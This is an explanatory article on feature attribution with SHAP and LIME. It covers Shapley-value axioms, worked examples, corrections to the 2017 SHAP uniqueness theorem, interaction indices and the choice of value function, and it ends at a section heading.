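# Explaining model predictions with SHAP and LIME: computing, reading and testing feature attributions

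## What feature attribution is and where the Shapley approach came from

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Such a model is a function fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the applicant will default. The variables in the input are called features, and they may be columns in a table (income, age), words in a text or patches of an image. An attribution method gives each feature a number, its attribution, which is positive if the feature's value raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The best known of these methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

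*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a Titanic passenger. Without any details about her, the predicted chance of survival is 32%. Given her sex, age group and ticket class, a naive Bayes classifier, which is a simple probabilistic model, raises it to 67%. Being female accounts for all of the increase, while travelling third class lowers the prediction and being an adult lowers it slightly. A neural network gives the same woman a lower chance of survival, and the attributions trace the difference to third class, which has a much larger negative contribution in that model. She did survive, but the attributions explain the models' predictions rather than her survival.

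An explanation of a single prediction like hers is local, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs, for instance by ranking the features by their average effect. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature may matter a lot overall but little near a particular input, and the reverse. For example, income might decide most loan applications but be irrelevant when the model rejects an applicant over a recent bankruptcy.

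### Contributions in a linear model

For a linear model the problem has an easy answer. Such a model multiplies each feature by a coefficient learned from the data and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

The contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction for $x$ is its coefficient times its distance from the mean:

$$\varphi_i(x) = \beta_i\,(x_i - E[X_i])$$

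Here $E[X_i]$ is the feature's average value. Without this subtraction, every applicant with an ordinary income would get a large "income" contribution.

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$ has two features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1 and so averaging zero. At the input $(\tfrac12, \tfrac13)$, $x_1$ contributes $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$ and $x_2$ contributes $-3 \times \tfrac13 = -1$. These contributions cancel, so the prediction is 4, the same as the model's average prediction, and you can't tell from the output alone that either feature mattered. The coefficients alone can also mislead, because −3 is larger in magnitude than 2, yet the two contributions are equal in size because $x_2$ is closer to its average than $x_1$ is.

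The contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property called completeness. The contribution of $x_1$ also doesn't depend on the value of $x_2$. This independence holds only for models without interactions between features, and most of the models that people want explained have many interactions.

### Why changing one feature at a time fails

Suppose the model is a black box that gives a prediction for any input but has no coefficients to look at. An obvious way to extend the linear recipe is to vary one feature over its possible values while holding the others fixed, average the resulting predictions, and subtract that average from the actual prediction. On a linear model, this gives exactly the contributions above. Two general explanation methods available by 2008 worked this way, and Kononenko had co-written one of them.

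Štrumbelj and Kononenko show the flaw with the Boolean expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. If we hide either value, the answer is still 1 because the other value is 1. The method therefore gives both inputs a contribution of zero, although they alone determine the answer.

With AND instead of OR, the error runs in the opposite direction. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, hiding one value in (1 AND 1) lowers the expected answer from 1 to ½, so each input gets ½ and the two together get 1. But the average answer over all inputs is ¼, which leaves only ¾ to divide between them. Changing one input at a time gives too little credit to inputs that can substitute for each other and too much to inputs that only have their effect in combination, because it doesn't measure what happens when several values are missing at once. Redundant features are common in real data (two lab tests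 for the same condition, say), so the OR problem arises in practice.

The remedy is to look at every subset of the features. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, and each yields a number. Game theory already had a rule for turning those $2^n$ numbers into $n$ attributions.

### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N$ and a value function $v$ that assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$, or subset of the players. The empty coalition has worth zero. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players. Then $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ keep their values from this input and the rest vary, minus the average prediction when all of them vary. Štrumbelj and Kononenko count every combination of values for the missing features equally in these averages. Other ways of filling in the missing values can produce different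 attributions.

The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the player's marginal contribution, the change in the coalition's worth when $i$ joins. To see where the fraction in front comes from, imagine that the players arrive one by one. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have exactly the members of $S$ arriving before $i$. So the formula averages $i$'s marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. "At random" here means that every coalition size gets the same total weight, so with three players the empty coalition counts for one third, the two single-player coalitions for one sixth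 each, and the coalition of both other players for one third.

Now the OR case. Of the four equally likely input pairs three give the answer 1, so with nothing known the expected answer is ¾. Knowing that either input is 1 settles the matter, and knowing both adds nothing more. Hence $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1 - \tfrac34 = \tfrac14$. There are two orders in which to reveal the values:

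| Order of arrival | Marginal contribution of $x_1$ | Marginal contribution of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average | 1/8 | 1/8 |

In each order, the value added first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders splits it equally. Each input gets ⅛, and together they account for the ¼ by which the prediction exceeds the base rate. Štrumbelj and Kononenko get the same figures using interactions. Each input contributes ¼ alone, but the two together also contribute ¼, not ½, so their interaction is −¼. Splitting that equally leaves each input with ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛. For (1 AND 1), the same calculation gives each input ⅜. These add up to the correct total of ¾, which changing one input at a time overshot.

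Any number of other rules would also divide the total. The argument for this one rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: $\sum_i \varphi_i(v) = v(N)$. The shares add up to the worth of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\varphi_i(v) = \varphi_j(v)$.
- Dummy: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\varphi_i(v) = 0$.
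- Additivity: $\varphi(v + w) = \varphi(v) + \varphi(w)$ for any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Some accounts list only three, because they fold the dummy axiom into efficiency. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's original efficiency axiom covered any group of players that accounts for the worth of every coalition, and required the group's shares to add up to its own worth. The full set of players is such a group, and so is the full set without a dummy. Both groups have the same worth, so their shares have the same total and the dummy gets zero.

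For predictions, the efficiency axiom means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property called completeness. Under symmetry, two features with identical influence get the same attribution, and under the dummy axiom a feature with no influence gets zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko base their case mainly on these axioms and say little about additivity, which is harder to justify as a matter of fairness. Additivity is useful in practice because, when a model sums the outputs of several smaller models, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the smaller models.

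All four axioms concern how to divide the worth of the coalitions once $v$ is given. They don't establish whether a particular $v$ describes well how a model behaves when some of its inputs are missing.

### From game theory to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a definition of a player's expected pay-off in a cooperative game. Statisticians arrived at the same calculation while working on a different problem. They often want to know which predictor in a linear regression matters most, and a natural measure is the share of the outcome's variance that each predictor explains. These shares are unambiguous when the predictors are uncorrelated, but correlated predictors explain some of the variance jointly, so each one's share depends on which enters the regression first.

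In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), the statistician Ulrike Grömping traces the idea of averaging over all orders in which predictors can enter a regression to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. She thinks it caught on slowly because the computation was heavy and the original justification ad hoc. Chevan and Sutherland generalised the idea in 1991 without recognising the Shapley value in it, and Stufken pointed out the connection a year later. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001), Lipovetsky and Conklin took the Shapley value directly from game theory as a remedy for multicollinearity (strong correlation among predictors), which distorts coefficients and can give a useful predictor a negative share of the explained variance. According to Pintér, in *Regression games*, they did not know the earlier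 papers. Pintér takes the repeated discovery as a sign that the idea is a natural one, while Grömping sees it as the result of a fragmented field in which researchers kept redoing existing work.

Her analysis also shows that a predictor with a coefficient of zero can receive a share of the explained variance, a result that is still disputed. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.8 and one has a coefficient of exactly zero, averaging over orders gives that one 32% of the explained variance (half the squared correlation). This is consistent with the dummy axiom because the predictor does explain some of the outcome when it is entered first, through its correlation with the other, so it is not a dummy in this game. Grömping defends the result for causal questions, since a predictor with a zero coefficient may influence the outcome through the other one. But 32% is the wrong answer for someone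 who wants to know which variables the fitted equation uses, because the equation does not use this one.

All this work divided the fit of a whole regression, which is a global quantity. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to divide a single prediction, for any classifier. Most types of model already had their own explanation methods, but a hospital or bank that replaced one type with another had to learn a new kind of explanation. A general method would spare users that and let them compare different models on the same case. Their earlier version had retrained the classifier on every subset of features. The 2010 paper avoids retraining by averaging over the missing values, and it estimates the result from a random sample of feature orders, which made the method usable on most of the data sets they tried. By 2014 they had extended it to regression models, which predict a quantity, and had tested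 the explanations on 122 computer science students. Working with pencil and paper, the students predicted a model's outputs more accurately when they could see the contributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME to help people judge whether to trust a model, arguing that accuracy on held-out data can hide serious faults. In one case they cite, a patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. A model could score well by exploiting that correlation, and the error would be hard to find from the predictions alone. A list of the features behind a prediction would include the patient ID and so expose the problem. LIME produces such a list without using the Shapley value. It queries the model on altered copies of an input and fits a small linear model to the predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the input. The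 aim is local fidelity, which means that the small model should behave like the original model near that input.

By 2017 there were many such methods and little understanding of how they related. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six of them, including LIME and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature present. They proved that, among explanations of this form and for a fixed treatment of missing features, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of desirable properties. SHAP values are the Shapley values that result when $v$ is the model's expected output given the known features.

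### Faithfulness and plausibility

A set of attributions can look right and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its prediction. The literature on language-processing models had often conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to show that judge.

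Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among works that don't distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. The criticism has some merit, because Lundberg and Lee support their method partly with user studies in which SHAP values agreed better with human intuition than rival methods did, and agreement with intuition is evidence of plausibility. A person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

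Measuring whether people perform better with the explanations than without them doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The students in the 2014 study had the harder task of predicting the model's own outputs. That task comes closer to testing faithfulness, but success at it shows only that the contributions carried usable information about the model.

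Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee that an attribution is faithful to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that some evaluations use completeness itself as a measure of faithfulness, which any method built to satisfy completeness passes trivially. A method that assigned the whole difference between the prediction and the average to the alphabetically first feature would also pass. The remaining axioms rule out that method, but only relative to a chosen value function. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) stresses that this choice substantially affects the attributions, and it lists misleading importance assignments under certain model structures among the known limitations of Shapley-based methods.

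The remaining option is to test the attributions against the model's behaviour. For example, *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model without them, and compares the drop in performance with the drops under competing rankings. Every test is a proxy, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and different tests make different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

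Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a yes-or-no verdict on a method's faithfulness is worth seeking. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find inputs where the two diverge. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a graded answer of that kind for an unusual set of inputs, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a network trained to split another network's internal activity into parts. It compared the attributions of 116 latents with the effects of steering them, that is, altering their activity directly. With a linear classifier, latents with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was moderate (0.256). For the direction of the effect,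 the correlation was −0.054, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.410 for the classifier's own learned weights. Latents inside a language model differ greatly from inputs such as incomes and ticket classes, so the result may not carry over to them. It does show that an attribution can help identify what matters to a model without indicating the direction of its effect.

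## What the SHAP framework proves and what it leaves to the user

Lundberg and Lee treat the explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right, a simple function that stands in for the complex one at a single input $x$:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Each $z'_i$ is a switch that is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $M$ is the number of features. The number $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the output with everything missing. A mapping $h_x$ converts any setting of the switches into an input the model can process, so it determines what "missing" means. For an image, one switch may control a whole patch of pixels. The model's output under the setting $z'$ is $f_x(z')$.

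Lundberg and Lee call every method whose explanations have this form an additive feature attribution method. They place six existing methods in the class, which differ in what happens when a switch is off:

| Method | What a missing feature means |
| --- | --- |
| LIME | The word is absent, or the image patch takes the average of the neighbouring pixels |
| DeepLIFT (neural networks) | The input takes a reference value that the user picks |
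| Layer-wise relevance propagation (neural networks) | The input takes the value zero |
| Shapley regression values | The analyst retrains the model without the feature |
| Shapley sampling values | The feature varies over the training data |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Nearly the same sampling scheme, which its inventors proposed independently |

Some of these methods share more than their form. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor of the SHAP paper, describes DeepLIFT's attributions as Shapley values for a linearised version of the network.

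Any base value and any list of $M$ numbers, even random ones, define some $g$ of the additive form. Lundberg and Lee add three properties to single out one list.

### Three properties and Young's theorem

- Local accuracy: $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i x'_i$, where $x'$ is the switch setting that represents the input itself. This is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$. A feature that the input already lacks gets no attribution. For a table with every column filled in, this property has no effect.
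- Consistency: write $z' \setminus i$ for $z'$ with feature $i$ switched off, so that switching it on changes the output by $f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i)$. If this change is at least as large in a second model $f'$ as in $f$, whatever the other switches are, then feature $i$ must get at least as large an attribution in $f'$.

Suppose a bank revises its model so that an applicant's income raises the score by at least as much as before, whichever other facts are known. Consistency requires that income's attribution not fall. If it did, the bank could conclude that the new model relies less on income when it actually relies on it more.

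Lundberg and Lee prove that only one explanation of the additive form has all three properties, and that its $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values. They base this on a result for cooperative games that Young proved in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) and published in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985). Young showed, without assuming additivity, that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity is the game-theoretic counterpart of consistency.

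The proof begins with a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games. By monotonicity, neither of the player's two shares can be lower than the other, so they are equal. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry gives everyone the same share and efficiency makes the shares add up to zero, so everyone gets zero. A dummy in any other game also has marginal contributions of zero, so it gets the same share, zero. The dummy axiom therefore follows from monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency.

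Young then takes games apart. Every game is a sum of simple pieces, each of which gives a fixed amount $c_R$ to any coalition that contains all of some group $R$, and nothing to other coalitions. Suppose we already know that the shares are unique for games with up to $k$ pieces, and consider a game with one more. If a player belongs to only some of the groups, we can delete the pieces for the other groups without changing that player's marginal contributions, and the smaller game fixes the share. The players who belong to every group are interchangeable, so they split whatever remains equally. This leaves no freedom anywhere, and each piece ends up divided equally among the members of its group:

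$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{c_R}{|R|}$$

Young's 1982 version covers only games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging. Games built from model predictions often don't meet that condition, but the argument works for all games and is simpler without the restriction.

### Two errors in the 2017 theorem

Young's theorem requires symmetry, which is not among Lundberg and Lee's three properties. They argue in their supplementary material that consistency implies it, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows with a counterexample that it doesn't. Suppose a model outputs 3 with two features present, 1 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Remove $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, and credit each with the drop in the output. The output falls from 3 to 1 and then to 0, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 1. These add up to 3, as local accuracy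 requires. Consistency also holds, because each attribution is one of the feature's marginal contributions and can't fall if none of them fall. But the two features are interchangeable and get different attributions, which violates symmetry.

The same is true of any weighted average over the orders in which features can arrive, according to *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on the 2017 paper. Shapley values are the special case in which every order has equal weight. The comment traces the mistake to a line of the proof that holds only if feature names can't affect the explanation.

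Unequal weights can be sensible. In the comment's hypothetical example, an analyst puts a health worker's probability of having COVID-19 at 0.98, given a fever, a positive nasal swab and no dry cough. Learning about the fever adds 0.10 to the probability if the swab result is unknown, but at most 0.05 once it is known. With equal weights, fever gets about 0.07. A clinic that always checks for fever before taking a swab could reasonably count only the orders in which fever comes before the swab, which would give fever 0.10. That would measure how much each check contributes in the clinic's own procedure, but someone debugging a model that receives all its inputs at once has no such order to use.

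Adding symmetry repairs the theorem, and Lee (2022) lists it among the axioms in her lecture slides on the Shapley value. In van Batenburg's corrected version, symmetry and consistency apply only to features present in the input, because symmetry over all features can contradict missingness. The correction also narrows Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. The conclusion holds for methods that treat interchangeable features alike, but a method that weights the feature orders unequally violates neither property.

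The other error is in the printed formula for the attributions, the paper's equation 8. The correct version is

$$\phi_i(f,x) = \sum_{z' \subseteq x',\; z'_i = 1} \frac{(|z'|-1)!\,(M-|z'|)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i)\bigr]$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present in $z'$, including $i$. The paper has $|z'|!\,(M-|z'|-1)!/M!$ instead. That is the right weight for a coalition that $i$ is about to join, but here $i$ is already a member. When every feature is present, the printed weight even calls for the factorial of −1.

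$M$ also has to count only the features present in the input. In Van Batenburg's example, the input has two of three possible features, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one and 2 with both. The printed formula gives each feature ½, which adds up to 1 instead of 2. The correct formula, with $M = 2$, gives each feature 1. According to the comment, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge the misprint in an errata document. The misprint matters mainly to people who implement the method from the paper.

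### A worked case with three features

Consider the model $f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2 + x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with (0, 0, 0) as the reference. A missing feature takes the value 0. The prediction is 2 and the base value is 0, so there are 2 units to divide. Six orders are possible:

| Order of arrival | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
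| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The corrected formula gives the same result without listing the orders. $x_1$ makes a non-zero marginal contribution only to the coalitions $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$. Their weights are $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$ and $2!\,0!/3! = 1/3$, which add up to ½. Young's decomposition is quicker still. It splits the model into two pieces worth 1 each, one for the pair $\{1,2\}$ and one for $x_3$ alone, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get half of the first piece.

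The model $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + x_3$, which has no interaction, would get the same attributions (½, ½, 1) at this input, so you can't tell from the attributions which of the two models produced them. If $x_1$ drops to 0, the product model's prediction falls by 1 and the additive model's falls by ½. If $x_2$ is already 0, the same change in $x_1$ has no effect on the product model's prediction but still lowers the additive model's by ½.

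Local accuracy guarantees only that $g$ agrees with the model when all features are present, which is less than the name can suggest. The choice of $\phi_0$ makes them agree when no features are present. In this example, $g$ matches the product model on four of the eight coalitions and is off by ½ on the other four. With only $x_1$ present, $g$ gives ½ and the model gives 0.

The result also depends on the reference. If the reference is (1, 0, 0) instead, $x_1$ is 1 whether or not it is present, so it gets 0 and $x_2$ gets the whole product. The attributions become (0, 1, 1), which satisfy local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry just as (½, ½, 1) did. The theorem gives one set of attributions for each value function but no basis for choosing between value functions.

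Lundberg and Lee state this condition, writing that the solution is unique "for a given simplified input mapping", but people can easily overlook it when they cite the theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP. In the survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Chen, Covert and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, emphasise that a machine-learning model is not a cooperative game until someone defines one. The worth of a coalition could even be the model's error instead of its prediction. Lundberg and Lee themselves use more than one value function in the 2017 paper. They define SHAP values by averaging over the missing features given the known ones (the conditional value function), then assume that the features are independent so that they can average regardless of the known ones (the marginal value function).

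### Interaction indices

The product in the worked case disappears because the explanation has no term for it. Lundberg and Lee mention interaction effects only as future work. Game theory offers a direct measure of them. For two features $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $S$ that contains neither,

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

This is the effect of adding both features minus the effects of adding each one separately. In the worked example, $\Delta_{12}$ is 1 with or without $x_3$, while $\Delta_{13}$ and $\Delta_{23}$ are always 0. An interaction index averages these differences over the coalitions $S$, much as the Shapley value averages marginal contributions.

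The averages can't simply join the ordinary Shapley values in one list, because the product would then count twice: ½ + ½ + 1 for the features plus 1 for the pair makes 3, but the prediction exceeds the base value by only 2. SHAP interaction values avoid this by moving the interaction out of the individual attributions. They assign half of it to each member of the pair and leave the rest of the feature's attribution as its main effect:

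| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to 2. The main effects on the diagonal are 0 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, as they should be, because neither feature affects the output without the other. The additive model $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + x_3$ would have ½, ½ and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so we can now distinguish the two models.

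The Faith-Shap index adds product terms such as $\phi_{12} z'_1 z'_2$ to the explanation $g$. The coefficients are those that make $g$ fit the model's outputs over the coalitions as closely as possible while matching them exactly for the full and empty coalitions. In the worked case, $g$ fits perfectly and reproduces the model's formula, with a coefficient of 1 on $z'_1 z'_2$, 1 on $z'_3$ and 0 on every other term.

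Pairwise interaction terms are not always enough. Take $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), again with zeros as the reference. Each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. If we allow interactions between pairs but not a three-way interaction, both SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap give every pair a total of ½ and every single feature −⅙. These values add up to the correct total (3 × ½ − 3 × ⅙ = 1), but no feature in this model lowers the output, either alone or combined with others. The negative values appear only because terms for single features and pairs have to represent a three-way product. Adding a three-way term removes them.

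Including interactions makes an explanation longer. Twenty features form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of all sizes, and an explanation with a number for every group would restate the value function rather than summarise it. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) connects SHAP to the functional ANOVA decomposition, which splits a function into one term for every subset of its inputs. It relates most of the difficulties in approximating SHAP to the number of terms to be estimated and to the choice of feature distribution. The Python package shapiq computes several interaction indices, including Faith-Shap, and lets the user set the largest group size. Pairs are a sensible place to start because they are enough to reveal a product like the one in the worked case, but an unexplained negative main effect is a reason to look at larger groups.

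### The sickness score and the shared profit

In two user studies, Lundberg and Lee found that SHAP values agreed better with human intuition than rival methods did. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and described simple models to them. One model calculated a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 if only one symptom was present, 2 if both were and 0 if neither was. Participants divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms.

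The first symptom to appear adds 5, and the second subtracts 3. The average is +1, so SHAP gives each symptom +1. This was also the most common answer among the 30 participants, though it may not have been a majority, because the paper doesn't report what share gave it.

Removing the fever raises the score from 2 to 5, and so does removing the cough instead. Yet each symptom has an attribution of +1. A doctor who read that as "this symptom is making the score higher than it would otherwise be" would have the direction wrong. An interaction index separates each symptom's main effect of +5 from the pair's interaction of 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. Half of that interaction goes to each symptom, which leaves an attribution of 5 − 4 = 1.

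Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation should agree with the explanations of people who understand the model. The assumption is more reasonable here than in most user studies because the participants could know every output of the model. But even then, several pairs of numbers accurately describe the symptoms' contributions. Each symptom contributes +5 on its own, −3 when the other is already there and +1 on average. These numbers measure different things, and asking participants to divide a score of 2 between the symptoms rules out +5 for each and −3 for each, because neither pair adds up to 2.

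The sickness score is also a weak test of SHAP in particular. Any method that divides up the whole score and treats the two interchangeable symptoms alike will give each +1, whether or not it averages over feature orders. Even a rule that always split the prediction equally among the features would give the same result.

The profit-sharing study with 52 participants is more demanding. Three men earn money according to the best score among them in a quiz. They get 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so the profit is \$5. An equal split would give each man about \$1.67. The Shapley value gives them \$3, \$2 and \$0. Either of the first two could have earned \$4 alone, so they split that amount equally, and the first man gets the remaining dollar because only he could earn it.

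The participants' agreement with SHAP is good evidence that the Shapley value matches people's idea of a fair division, but much weaker evidence that it describes the model faithfully. The profit would still have been \$5 if the second man had stayed at home, so his \$2 credit is a poor guide to what his absence would have changed. A loan applicant who wants to know which change would reverse a rejection learns more from the model's output after that change than from a feature's fair share of the credit.

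## Choosing what it means for a feature to be missing

To compute SHAP values for a loan applicant, we need the model's output given, say, her income but not her age. Most models can't process an input with a missing value, so we have to fill the gap or build another model that doesn't use age. This choice determines the value function $v$, and therefore what the attributions mean. It is the first decision in computing SHAP values, but it is easy to make without noticing because the software has a default.

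### Four value functions

Let $x_S$ be the values of the known features in the input we want to explain, and let $\bar S$ be the set of missing features.

The simplest option fills the gaps from a single reference input $x'$, such as a row of zeros or an average applicant:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

This takes one call to the model per coalition and assumes nothing about how the features are distributed.

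The marginal value function averages over many references:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

We take each row of the reference data, overwrite the known features with the applicant's values, and average the model's predictions over the rows. The resulting Shapley values equal the average of those we would get by using each row as the only reference. Because each row supplies all the missing values together, the missing features stay correlated with one another but not with the known ones.

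Some methods draw each missing feature separately, which breaks those correlations too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this also changes the total that the attributions add up to. Suppose a model multiplies two binary inputs that are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the rows. The average output is ½ over real rows but ¼ when we draw the inputs separately. At (1, 1), where the output is 1, the attributions add up to ½ if we use real rows and ¾ if we draw the inputs separately.

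The conditional value function averages only over inputs that share the known values:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

If an applicant earns \$200,000, the conditional version fills in a missing home value with one typical of people with that income, while the marginal version draws it from all applicants, whatever they earn.

The fourth option is to retrain without the missing features:

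$$v(S) = f_S(x_S)$$

Here $f_S$ is a separate model trained on only the features in $S$. If every model were perfect, $f_S$ would output the average outcome given those features, and retraining would give the same result as the conditional value function. Real models are imperfect, and Chen, Covert and colleagues object that the retrained models are unrelated to the original, so the result does not really explain it. Retraining with 20 features also requires more than a million models.

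The definition of SHAP values uses the conditional value function, but many programs that compute "SHAP values" use the marginal one, as Lundberg and Lee do in their estimates. The two are equal if the features are independent. If the model is also linear, the marginal average equals a single prediction with every missing feature set to its mean, which saves computation.

### Two correlated features

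Consider the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which does not use its second input. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain why the prediction at (1, 1) is 1 when the average prediction is 0.

| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing. The marginal value function fills in $x_1$ from the whole population, where it averages 0. The conditional one fills it in from cases with $x_2 = 1$, where it averages 0.8.

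With the marginal column, $x_1$ adds 1 in both orders and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). With the conditional column, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.6. $x_2$ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.4, so the attributions are (0.6, 0.4). Grömping's zero-coefficient predictor received a share of the explained variance for the same reason.

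At (1, −1) the prediction is still 1, but the conditional attributions become (1.4, −0.4). Changing an input that the model ignores has changed the attributions of both features.

With retraining, the attributions also depend on the outcome that the models are trained to predict. If the outcome is $x_1$ plus some noise, the best model based on $x_2$ alone predicts 0.8, and we get (0.6, 0.4) again. But suppose the outcome equals $x_2$, and the original model was badly trained and uses $x_1$ instead. Good models retrained on one feature would then predict 0.8 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$. The attributions would be (0.4, 0.6), which gives more credit to the feature that the original model ignores.

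The marginal answer is useful to a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. If the source of $x_2$ broke down and delivered random numbers, the predictions wouldn't change, as (1, 0) correctly implies. The conditional answer measures how much each value reveals about the prediction. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ can expect a prediction of 0.8.

That can matter for fairness. Suppose $x_2$ is a protected characteristic and $x_1$ is a close proxy for it, such as a postcode. The marginal attribution of the characteristic is zero because the formula doesn't use it, but the predictions can still disadvantage people through the proxy. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) used conditional values on census income data to detect this kind of hidden dependence. A plain correlation between the predictions and the characteristic would also reveal it.

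### Use by the model or information in the data

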